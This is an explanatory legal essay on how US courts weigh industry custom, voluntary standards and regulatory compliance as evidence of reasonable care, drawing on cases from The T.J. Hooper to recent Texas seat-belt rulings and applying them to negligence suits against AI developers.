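# Industry Custom and Regulatory Compliance as Evidence of Reasonable Care in AI Tort Cases

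## How do courts judge reasonable care, and why is industry custom not the last word?

In the United States, a person injured by an AI system can sue the company that built it for negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same circumstances. The company may respond that it was careful because it followed the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or because it did what the rest of its industry does. Courts generally admit that response as evidence but rarely let it decide the case, for reasons that judges developed in much older cases about railroads and tugboats.

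NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework. A firm that follows the framework assigns responsibility for AI risk within the organization, works out where a system will run and whom it might harm, tests for those harms, and decides which to act on. NIST calls these four functions govern, map, measure and manage. The framework has no passing score, and each firm sets its own tolerance for risk.

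ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is more formal. To meet it, a firm must adopt an AI policy, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, choose controls and justify the ones it leaves out, audit itself, and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the firm's management system, but this does not certify that any particular model is safe.

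### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care; the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care; the breach caused the harm, and the connection was close enough for the law to hold the defendant liable; and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Evidence about standards and industry practice bears mostly on breach. Because the plaintiff must also prove causation, a developer that skipped a test every competitor runs can still win if the test would not have caught the fault.

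The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty of care. The judge decides only when the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable jurors could not disagree. So in practice, a rule about custom governs what evidence of it jurors may hear and how the judge tells them to use it.

The best-known attempt to say what reasonable care amounts to is a piece of algebra. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of her was away, and Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, had to decide whether his absence was a fault. Hand proposed comparing three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due when

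B < P × L

*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) explains that the relevant P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of an accident. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 and the accident would cost $10 million. If the safeguard removes a 1-in-100 chance of the accident, it saves $100,000 on average, and the firm should have adopted it. If it removes a 1-in-1,000 chance, it saves $10,000 on average, and the firm could reasonably do without it.

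It is unclear how much courts use the formula. Hemel cites another scholar, Richard Wright, for the view that they rarely mention it and use it even less, and judges normally describe a reasonable person to jurors without giving them the formula. But the formula is useful for thinking about custom, because it shows that custom could be evidence of how much a precaution costs and how much danger people in the trade think it removes.

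### The T.J. Hooper

Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand wrote the opinion that lawyers still cite on custom. The trial judge and the appeals court saw the facts in that case differently.

On March 7, 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, in fair weather, each towing three coal barges north. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, and by noon the next day both were in a gale near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, its pumps failed, and it sank on March 10 after its crew had got off. The cargo owners sued the barge owner, and both sides blamed the tugs.

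A federal trial court sitting in admiralty, without a jury, first heard the dispute in 1931, in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*. Judge Coxe found nothing in the sky or the barometer that should have led the tugs Hooper and Montrose to take shelter. But four other tugs, each towing three loaded barges, had left the Virginia Capes that same afternoon, and all four put in at the breakwater. The three of their masters who testified had all received weather forecasts by radio, and Coxe concluded that none of the three would have stopped without the forecasts. The case against the Hooper and the Montrose therefore depended on whether they had a duty to carry a working receiver. Each carried a radio that belonged to its master, but the Hooper's was practically useless before the tug left port, and the Montrose's was homemade and did not work well enough to matter.

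Coxe held that the duty existed, and he based it on custom. A captain called by the tugs' own side testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had radios. Many of those sets belonged to the masters and were not supplied by the owners, but Coxe thought their use so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice". On this reasoning, the tugs lost because they had fallen below the standard of their own trade.

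The appeals court affirmed the result but read the evidence differently. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) thought coastwise carriers had no general custom of equipping their tugs with radios, because only one company did so and the rest left the matter to their crews. A suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable with upkeep. It would have picked up the evening forecast of March 8, which predicted that the winds would become "fresh to strong", whereas the morning forecast had called them only "increasing". The master of the Montrose admitted that he would certainly have put in to port if he had heard such a report.

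Hand did not accept as a complete defense that most of the business had not yet adopted receivers. He reasoned that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the standard of care, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must in the end decide what care requires, and some precautions are so imperative that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them too.

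People quote that passage more often than Hand's statement a few lines later that "here there was no custom at all as to receiving sets". Some tugs had them and some did not, so the court could at least hold that the owners who thought them necessary were right and the others too slack. To decide the appeal, Hand needed only the narrower proposition that a defendant in a divided trade cannot excuse the lack of a cheap and useful device by pointing to others who also lack it. The broader proposition, that a whole industry's settled practice can be negligent, went beyond the facts. Hand cited earlier decisions for it, two of them from the US Supreme Court, and later courts took up this broader proposition.

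The two judges disagreed about custom mostly because they counted different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio aboard, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. Anyone trying to prove a custom among AI developers will meet the same difficulty, since even if nearly all of them test their models before release, only two or three may test for the hazard at issue by a particular method.

### Epstein's criticism and a reply

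In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992) reexamined the record and concluded, by Hemel's account, that Hand had got the facts wrong, because at least 90 percent of tugs on the East Coast carried radios. Epstein also accused Hand of taking precedents out of context to produce "a populist manifesto for the tort law".

The factual charge damages the opinion more than the result. If nine tugs in ten had radios, the Hooper and the Montrose were below custom and should have lost anyway, on the same ground as at trial. The 90 percent figure is also less solid than it sounds, because in Coxe's opinion it rests on one captain's testimony and includes the masters' personal radios, which Hand declined to count.

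A more serious objection comes from William Landes and Richard Posner, two founders of the economic analysis of law. They argued in 1987, as Hemel reports, that if a safety device is worth much more to customers than it costs, "it is impossible to understand why the device is not customary in the industry". A tug owner could install the radio, raise the price of a tow by less than the customer saves in lost coal, and still profit. If hardly anyone does so, the device is probably not worth its price, and a judge who orders it is probably making a mistake. On this view, courts should defer to custom wherever the injurer and the injured do business with each other. Epstein similarly still defends custom across a wide range of tort and contract disputes in his later paper, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*.

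Hemel's reply is that sensible firms can share a bad custom when nobody has paid to find out that it is bad. The argument runs on a small example. Without a radio, a tug has a 10-in-1,000 chance of a loss worth 1,000, so its expected loss is 10. A radio costs 7. It will cut the expected loss either to 1 or to 9, with even odds, and the owner does not know which. For 2, the owner can commission a study and find out. Here are the owner's choices if the owner must pay for every accident:

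| Choice | Study | Radio | Expected accident loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install a radio without a study | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Study first, install only if the radio works well | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

Doing nothing is cheapest for each owner, so every owner does nothing. Suppose there are 100 tugs. There is an even chance that the study would reveal a saving of 2 per tug (9 in avoided losses, less 7 for the radio), so the knowledge is worth 1 per tug on average, or 100 to the whole trade, against a cost of 2. Nobody pays for the study, because each owner would rather wait for another to pay and then copy the answer. In a lawsuit, however, a plaintiff with a claim of 1,000 and an even chance that the study will support it has good reason to spend 2 on an expert, and a judgment can then make the answer known to the whole trade.

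This does answer the word "impossible", but it is a much less convincing case for juries. Hemel concedes most of the difficulties: negligence suits usually settle before a court finds anything, a verdict alone may not show what the jurors thought of the precaution, and courts make mistakes. The tugboat radio is also a strained example, since its benefits were obvious without a study. A better example is Hemel's suit over a four-wheel-drive pickup truck without a backup braking system, where intuition does not settle whether the extra brakes were worth the money.

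Hemel also concedes that the argument for distrusting an industry's customs weakens when a handful of firms dominate it, because each firm then has reason to pay for safety research itself. That describes the leading AI developers fairly well. But Hemel adds that market power is itself a reason to doubt that competition produced an industry's customs.

### The modern rule, and a shower door

The law has settled somewhere between Hand's "never" and the deference his critics wanted. Lawyers usually take the rule from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of common-law rules, which courts often follow although they are not themselves law. Under § 295A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the customs of the community, or of others in like circumstances, are factors to take into account, but they do not control where a reasonable person would not follow them. Section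 13 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical and emotional harm (2010) splits the rule in two. Following custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, and does not rule out a finding of negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, and does not compel that finding. (Medicine is the main exception: there the profession's customary practice largely defines reasonable care.)

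This is closer to Hand's view than the dispute over *The T.J. Hooper* might suggest. Hand wrote that custom is "never" the measure of care, but he granted in the same passage that a trade's practices may be persuasive.

Plaintiffs also use custom as evidence. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in New York, was sliding open his glass bathtub door when it shattered and cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass, though it looked the same as tempered safety glass. An expert testified that shatterproof glazing for bathroom enclosures had come into common use since the early 1950s, and Trimarco's lawyers also presented warnings about plain glass from federal agencies and from groups such as the National Safety Council and the American National Standards Institute. The landlord's own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords who installed shower glass customarily used plastic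 or safety glass. The jury set the damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40 percent for Trimarco's own carelessness.

An intermediate appeals court dismissed the case because a landlord had no duty to replace an existing door unless someone had warned of the danger. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, Fuchsberg (1982), writing for New York's highest court, disagreed and held that the evidence of custom was enough to go to a jury and to support its verdict. That evidence mainly concerned what landlords did when they installed or replaced glass, and this landlord had not been doing either. Fuchsberg left it to the jurors to decide whether the modest price of safety glass, its ready availability and the growing custom of using it had made a once acceptable door unacceptable. What counts as reasonable care can therefore change even if the product does not, and a company that keeps an old AI model in service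 is in a similar position to the landlord.

Separate rules govern the use of statutes as evidence of reasonable care. The trial judge had let the jurors hear about a statute requiring safety glass in new installations from July 1973. Because Trimarco's door was older, the court ordered a new trial on liability instead of letting him keep his award.

### Why custom counts, and where it counts least

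Fuchsberg collected the usual reasons for considering custom. A common practice reflects the judgment and experience of many people. It is also evidence that a precaution is practical, because others take it every day. And it gives everyone in the trade a chance to learn the safer way, so a court can treat a defendant as having known of it or as careless for not knowing. For that purpose, the custom need not be universal, but it must be fairly well defined within the same line of business. Custom also affects what people expect. A tenant who steps into a bathtub assumes the door is the kind landlords install.

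In Hand's formula, custom is evidence about the burden of taking a precaution and about how seriously experienced people take the danger. It seems to be better evidence for plaintiffs than for defendants. If most firms take a precaution, that is strong evidence that it was possible and affordable, but most firms may omit one because it was too expensive, because nobody had looked into it, or because the harm fell on someone else.

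Fuchsberg therefore insisted on a second step: the jurors must be satisfied that a custom is itself reasonable before it can settle anything. The opinion quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, from a 1903 railroad case that Hand had also cited: "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done". Holmes added that what ought to be done depends on reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually live up to it.

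Relying on custom also disadvantages firms that want to do better than their peers. The essay *Torts and Innovation* argues that courts which use custom as a benchmark in effect tax innovators and subsidize those who replicate conventional technology. The *Restatement (Third)* reduces this effect a little, since a departure from custom counts against a defendant only if it increased the risk. But whether a new technique increased the risk may not become clear until after an accident and a trial.

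Custom is weakest as evidence of reasonable care when the people in danger are not the industry's customers. Posner (1993), writing as a federal appeals judge, made this distinction in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, a dispute over a barge that slipped its moorings on a Chicago canal in 1988 and hit another dock and two boats. Custom required the barge's owner to tie it up with enough sound rope and the dock's operator to inspect the ropes afterward, and each firm blamed the other. Posner treated custom as a good guide to dividing liability between them. Barge owners and dock operators depend on each other's work and on the same customers, so their customary division of labor is probably a cheap way to prevent runaway barges, and the trial judge did not need to reexamine the economics of barge transport. The owners of the damaged dock and boats, however, were strangers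 to both firms. Posner called the rule that complying with custom is no defense "obviously sound" when strangers are harmed, because neither firm would lose business by endangering them and a custom that suited the trade might ignore their losses.

By that reasoning, *The T.J. Hooper* is an awkward leading case for the rule, because the barge owner sued the tugs under a towing contract, and custom deserves most respect when the victim is a customer. Many AI injuries would involve victims who are not customers. A pedestrian struck by a driverless car has bought nothing from its developer, and neither has the owner of a bank account that a thief empties with the help of an AI agent. Subscribers are customers, so Posner's argument gives a developer's customary precautions more weight when they sue, but it assumes that they can see the risk well enough to pay more for a safer product or switch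 to another developer.

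## When does obeying a statute or regulation protect a defendant?

Obeying a safety statute or regulation usually helps a defendant in court about as much as following industry custom does, even though lawmakers or an agency, not the regulated firms, set the rule. Jurors may count compliance as evidence of reasonable care and still find the defendant careless. Violating a safety rule has a much stronger effect because it can establish breach by itself.

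Lawyers call the rule about violations negligence per se. Under § 14 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical harm, a person who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class of people it protects. The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog*, which New York's highest court decided in 1920. Martin was driving a buggy at night without the lights that the law required, and died in a collision with Herzog's car. The trial judge told the jurors that the missing lights were some evidence of Martin's negligence but not negligence in themselves, and they found Martin blameless. The higher court held that the unexcused omission was "negligence in itself" and upheld an order for a new trial. (The rule hurt the injured side here, because in New York at that time a victim whose own negligence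 contributed to an accident recovered nothing.)

The word "unexcused" matters because courts excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people from behind as they pushed carts along a highway. A statute required pedestrians to walk facing traffic, but they had walked with it because far fewer cars were using that side. The same court excused the violation because obeying the statute would have put them in more danger. Section 15 of the *Restatement (Third)* now lists this excuse and several others, including a reasonable but failed attempt to comply.

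A violation must also relate to the carelessness that the plaintiff alleges. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives the example of *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where the defendant had treated a patient without a medical license. The court would not let jurors infer negligence from the missing license alone, because an unlicensed person can still treat a patient competently. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that an AI developer might be in a similar position if it ignored the standards recognized under the European Union's AI Act but met comparable standards from elsewhere.

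The leading statement on compliance is § 288C of the *Restatement (Second)*, under which a defendant who obeys a statute or regulation can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Section 16 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume keeps that rule and sensibly adds that nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution the law forbids.

### Why courts treat most safety rules as minimums

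The rule on compliance goes back to railroad crossing cases. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that taking the precautions a statute required at a crossing did not settle whether a railroad had been careful. The Court reasoned that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what ordinary care would require in every case. They write rules for crossings in general, and a particular crossing may have a hazard such as a blind curve. Later courts accepted that if a crossing had no unusual hazards, a judge could rule that the statutory precautions were enough. The commentary to § 288C preserves that possibility.

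Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, uses Hand's formula to explain how a regulation can be a minimum standard. Suppose a precaution costs 6 and would reduce expected losses from one hazard by 4 and from another by 5. Regulators asked only about the first hazard would rightly not require the precaution, since 6 is more than 4. A court has to count both hazards, which total 9, so it can find that the firm should have taken the precaution without contradicting the regulators' decision.

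The same reasoning explains why violating a rule counts for more than obeying one. If one hazard is enough to justify a precaution, two hazards certainly are, so a firm that omits a required precaution also fails the court's test. Critics have long complained that courts defer to regulators when a defendant breaks a rule but not when it obeys one. Geistfeld argues that courts defer in both cases, and that the results differ because most rules cover only part of the danger. That seems a better defense of the law than the maxim that safety rules are minimums, because it also shows what a defendant would have to prove for compliance to protect it.

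### Federal preemption

The strongest protection is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. It does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. Congress can preempt claims expressly through a clause in a statute, or courts can infer preemption when a firm could not obey both federal and state law, when a state claim would obstruct a federal objective, or when federal regulation leaves no room for state law.

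In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an express clause in the federal statute on medical devices barred tort claims over a balloon catheter that had ruptured during a procedure to open a patient's artery. The clause prohibits states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed and approved the catheter before it went on sale, and the Court treated a tort duty to make a safer one as an additional state requirement.

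Honda avoided liability in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) even though the federal vehicle safety statute provides that compliance with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The plaintiff argued that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag. But federal regulators had let manufacturers choose among airbags and other automatic restraints because they wanted a mix of devices to come into use gradually. The Supreme Court held the claim preempted because a tort duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan.

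The defendants lost in two cases that look similar at first. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of an arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and argued that the label should have warned more strongly against giving the drug that way. The FDA had approved the label, but Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, as it had for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without first getting the agency's permission. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat propeller with no guard killed a woman. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, but the Court held that this decision did not forbid states from requiring them.

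The amount of regulation therefore has very little effect on whether a defendant is protected. The FDA supervises drugs at least as closely as it does devices, yet only the drug maker could be sued. The outcomes depended on whether Congress had written a clause that covered tort claims or, failing that, whether a verdict would undo a deliberate choice by regulators. Even a regulation that gives manufacturers options may not protect a manufacturer that picks one of them. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal standard let carmakers choose between two types of seat belt for certain seats, and the Court allowed a suit over the less protective type because keeping that choice open was not an important aim of the regulators.

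Hurwitz and Lu warn that firms often assume complying with a regulator's preferred standards will shield them from tort claims, which "is frequently mistaken". Compliance would normally shield an AI developer only if Congress, or an agency with authority from Congress, had clearly displaced state claims.

### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

A state can also change its own tort law to make compliance conclusive. Michigan did so for prescription drugs in 1995. If the FDA had approved a drug, and the drug and its labeling complied with the approval, an injured patient could not win a products liability suit against the maker or seller.

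The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* sets out the exceptions to the immunity. The immunity did not cover drugs sold after the FDA had ordered them off the market, or companies that had bribed FDA officials to get or keep an approval. It also did not protect a company that had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information if the truth would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. This last exception was hard for an injured patient to prove, because the patient had to show both that the company had hidden something and what the FDA would have done if it had known.

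Patients challenged the statute, arguing that it gave Michigan's lawmaking power to a federal agency. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the Supreme Court of Michigan upheld the immunity as a legitimate use of the legislature's authority.

In December 2023, Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal of Michigan's immunity for drug manufacturers. Her office said that Michigan was joining the 49 other states that let people harmed by prescription drugs take legal action against the manufacturers. According to JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity*, the repeal took effect on February 13, 2024, and probably does not help people injured before then. It left in place a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that a compliant manufacturer is not liable.

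### How plaintiffs fight the Texas presumption

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion a court must draw from a proven fact unless the other side brings enough evidence against it. Texas adopted one for product designs in 2003. If a manufacturer shows that its design complied with a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk that caused the injury, the law presumes it is not liable. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment that the standard was adequate.

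The plaintiffs did both in the Texas Court of Appeals' *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (2021). An SUV rear-ended the Reavis family's Lexus at more than 45 miles an hour. The front seats gave way, the parents slid backward, and their heads struck their two small children, who suffered skull fractures and brain injuries. The car met the federal standard for seat strength, but the family's expert showed the jurors videos in which a lawn chair and a banquet chair passed the same test. Toyota's seat exceeded the requirement by more than 600 percent, and a Toyota expert agreed that the requirement, taken by itself, had proved inadequate. The standard had not changed significantly since 1967.

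The evidence of withheld or misleading information was weaker. Two US senators wrote to Toyota in 2016 about collapsing seats, and the company replied in general terms about its "long and robust safety culture". The plaintiffs contrasted this reply with Toyota's admission in 2014 that it had misled customers about unintended acceleration, a different defect. They also produced an internal document that listed a delay in federal safety regulations as a "win". The appeals court thought jurors could find the company's reply misleading, but a general claim about safety culture seems unlikely to have affected regulators' view of a seat standard.

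The judgment was about $213 million. The parties settled while Toyota's appeal was pending (Posgate, 2021, *Toyota and Reavis Family Reach Settlement*). In January 2022, the Supreme Court of Texas vacated both lower courts' judgments without considering the merits. *Reavis* is therefore useful as an example of the evidence that can persuade a jury, but much less useful as precedent.

Two years later the same court, the Supreme Court of Texas, made the presumption considerably harder to overcome in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024). The case concerned a minivan's rear middle seat belt, which hung from the ceiling and clipped to an anchor beside the passenger's hip. The anchor could be detached to let the seat fold flat. Sarah Milburn, riding in an Uber, buckled the belt without knowing that the anchor was detached, so she had only a strap across her chest when a crash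 left her quadriplegic. In her lawyers' tests, 50 of 53 people made the same mistake. The jury found that the federal standard allowing this belt was inadequate, and the trial court awarded her almost $26 million.

The Supreme Court of Texas overturned the award. It reasoned that the presumption would have no effect if proof of a defective design were also enough to prove the standard inadequate, since the plaintiff has to prove a defect anyway. Milburn needed evidence that the standard itself was inadequate. In 2004, federal regulators had weighed the risk that people might misuse detachable belts against the cost of other designs and the loss of cargo space. Milburn's expert on how people use products had not read the federal standards or their history. The court left room for plaintiffs who can show that regulators overlooked an important problem or weighed the evidence badly, or that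 new technology or injury data had since made a standard inadequate.

Justice Devine, dissenting in the Supreme Court of Texas, objected that the legislature had left juries, not "federal bureaucrats", to judge whether federal standards are adequate. The majority's reading makes it much harder for an injured person, who will in most cases need a witness who knows how the agency sets its standards. But the dissent's reading would give manufacturers little more protection than they had before 2003, when jurors could already consider compliance. The lawn-chair evidence in *Reavis* might still succeed today because it concerned the standard and not just the car, although the plaintiffs would have to address the regulators' reasons for not simply requiring stronger seats.

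A defendant must also show that the standard addressed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), an airbag failed to inflate, allegedly because of bad wiring connectors. The car had passed the federal crash tests, but the presumption did not apply because those tests measured how well airbags protect people when they inflate.

The Texas court counted ten other states with similar presumptions, most of which do not specify how a plaintiff can rebut them. Kansas allows a plaintiff to rebut the presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions, which removes much of the protection it gives defendants.

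### Products liability

In some states, products liability, the law of harm from defective products, depends on the product rather than the maker's care. Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)* volume on products (1998), which closely follows the negligence rules, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance is relevant to whether a product is defective but does not rule out a defect.

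Not every state lets the jury hear about compliance. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a collapsed scaffold, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of evidence that the design met industry and government standards. The court reasoned that compliance "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct, which is irrelevant in a strict-liability case. That reasoning is difficult to apply to a test that balances a design's risks against its usefulness, because a standard may contain good evidence about how dangerous a design is and whether a safer one would work, whatever it suggests about the manufacturer's diligence.

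The plaintiffs in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) argued that a pickup truck was defective because it lacked electronic stability control as standard equipment. The California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry custom can be admissible in a strict-liability case, depending on its purpose. A manufacturer may use such evidence to show the trade-offs between designs, for instance, but not to show that it behaved as reasonably as its competitors. Jurors may find that distinction hard to keep in mind. Hurwitz and Lu point out that industry standards are largely irrelevant when the complaint is that one item was made incorrectly, because the question is then whether the item matched its own design.

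European Union law has a similar asymmetry. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Complying with a legal requirement is a defense only if doing so made the product defective.

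### When should compliance be enough?

The best-known proposal to give compliance more weight is the American Law Institute's 1991 *Reporters' Study*. As Geistfeld reports it, the argument was mainly that regulators are better placed than courts to decide, because they have specialized knowledge and can look at a product's effects on everyone, while a judge and jury see one case and one injured person. Firms that face tort liability on top of regulation may also hold back products that do more good than harm.

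Geistfeld accepts much of this on three conditions. Regulators must have considered every risk that the tort duty covers for the disputed design feature. They must have sought the best level of safety, not just a minimum. And the available technology, its cost and the known risks must not have changed significantly since. When these conditions are met, Geistfeld thinks a court should refuse to require a precaution that the regulators rejected as too expensive, because the court would be repeating their calculation and reaching the opposite answer. The commentary to § 4 of the products *Restatement* is similar but more cautious. It allows a court to treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came from a deliberative process that was "full, fair, and thorough".

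The two Texas cases show how much these conditions matter. In *Milburn*, regulators had examined the specific belt design, its likely misuse and the main alternative only a few years before Honda built the van. In *Reavis*, the number in the regulation was 35 years old when Toyota built the car, and every manufacturer exceeded it. If compliance were always conclusive, courts would have to treat the two cases alike.

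Opponents of a broader defense doubt that agencies often meet such conditions. They usually point to the FDA, since prescription drugs are among the most heavily regulated products in the United States. In 2007, the FDA oversaw products that made up about a quarter of all consumer spending, and one of its own subcommittees reported that year that it suffered from "serious scientific deficiencies". A decade earlier, the torts scholar Michael Green had examined drug regulation and concluded that complete immunity based on FDA approval "seems ill-advised". Some dangers are discovered only after many people have used a product. Lawsuits can uncover information that a company kept from its regulator, but a full defense would end many lawsuits before the plaintiff could demand the documents.

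An industry can also capture its regulator, gaining so much influence that the rules come to serve the industry. Toyota's internal "win" suggests why critics worry about this, though lobbying to delay a rule does not prove that the existing rule is bad. Capture is a stronger objection to making compliance conclusive than to admitting it as evidence, because jurors who hear about a weak standard can also hear how it became weak.

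The defendant has to prove that the conditions hold, because courts now presume that a regulation sets only a minimum. Geistfeld defends this presumption as a reasonable guess about how regulation usually works, because covering every risk of every product is extraordinarily difficult. A legislature with more confidence in its regulators can reverse the burden, as Colorado has done by presuming that a product is not defective if it complied with a government safety code. For AI, the courts' presumption seems safer, since a precaution that regulators reject as too costly or unproven could become cheap and routine before they revisit the rule.

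## What would following an AI standard or common industry practice prove in court?

Most AI standards are voluntary, so a court would probably treat them much as it treats industry custom. A developer that skipped a precaution most of its competitors take would have difficulty defending itself at trial, while one that took every customary precaution would have a good argument but could still lose. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn developers in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organization RAND, that if most or many firms take a precaution, courts will typically regard that as strong evidence that omitting it is negligent. Their examples include testing models for dangerous capabilities, watching for dangerous use of hosted models, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A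 developer that leaves one of these out is less likely to be found negligent if it does something comparably rigorous instead.

Other firms' precautions can also show that a danger was foreseeable. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing only if that wrongdoing was foreseeable. If several leading developers guard against hackers misusing their models, another developer will find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

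Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey therefore suggest that safety-minded developers publicize their procedures and have industry bodies adopt them as formal standards, because courts may then expect the same of everyone else. This should work better for raising expectations than for lowering them, since a court can still find a whole industry's standard too lax. Plaintiffs can also question who wrote a standard. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin case in which evidence about a standards committee's membership raised doubts that the committee represented a broad cross-section. Plaintiffs could ask the same question about a standard from the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI industry supports.

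### What courts have done with older standards

To see how courts treat standards, Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 cases from the legal database Westlaw with a relevant discussion of industry standards, many of them about machinery, vehicles and tools. They conclude that compliance is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself.

The survey isn't a comprehensive sample, and because it covers only reported decisions, it misses suits that settled quietly. Hurwitz and Lu sort the cases by the questions judges asked and don't count the outcomes, so "almost never" is their reading and not a measured rate. They also gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, had it look for more patterns and draft the parts on the cases and on AI, and then revised the text. The paper still contains some errors, including a footnote that combines two unrelated cases under one name.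 The main conclusion is still believable because it agrees with the Restatements, but a lawyer should check any individual citation before relying on it.

Judges first ask what a standard is supposed to prove. It might show what a careful firm would have done, or only that a precaution was possible or that people knew about a danger. The date of the standard matters differently for each of these. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs rely on a standard published after Skyjack built the lift in question, because they used it to show that a more stable design was feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. An AI testing standard from 2027 could help show that a test was feasible in 2026, but it would be weak evidence that careful developers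 already knew they needed it.

The standard also has to fit the defendant and the risk. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), a federal judge in Wisconsin considered workplace-safety regulations irrelevant and misleading in a suit against a manufacturer, because they bind employers. This issue will come up constantly with AI, because one company may train a model, a second build an application on it, and a third use the application. A standard written for the third proves little about the first.

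Finally, someone has to explain the standard to the jurors, usually an expert witness whose methods the judge has found reliable. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), the judge excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards but never applied them. Jurors can't judge for themselves whether a company fine-tuned a model sensibly, so Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes about AI standards will often be disputes about which experts may testify.

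### Why AI standards may carry less weight

Industry custom is persuasive largely because it reflects experience. Federal car safety standards came after decades of crashes, and railroad standards after decades of derailments and collisions. AI standards have arrived before the industry has much of an accident record to learn from. Hurwitz and Lu argue that there is little "collective or cumulative learning" for these standards to capture, which makes it riskier to assume that anything they leave out is unnecessary.

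AI standards also mostly prescribe processes. The federal seat-strength rule in *Reavis* was poor, but it specified a test, and jurors could watch a lawn chair pass it. Nobody can test a model against ISO/IEC 42001 in that way. A developer would use policies, audit records and an expert's interpretation of them to prove compliance, and all of that evidence could be in order even if the model was dangerous.

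AI systems also change after release. A court judging a car's design usually looks at the car as the company sold it, but a developer may have updated its model many times before someone gets hurt. The parties would have to establish which version caused the harm and what developers knew at that point. If the developer added a safeguard after the accident, the federal rules of evidence generally bar the plaintiff from using that change to prove negligence. The plaintiff may still use it to show that the safeguard was feasible, if the developer disputes that.

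Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that courts may be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough, because jurors would otherwise have no clear benchmark. That seems a real possibility when the defendant is sympathetic and has many risk assessments on file. But courts have less reason to defer to AI engineers than to doctors, who belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its own members.

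### An invented example

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on a monitoring system that no competitor uses, and the system would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. That would reduce the expected loss from $10 million a year to $5 million, a saving larger than the system's cost. Under Hand's formula, the developer should have bought the system, and jurors could find it negligent for not doing so even though it followed industry custom.

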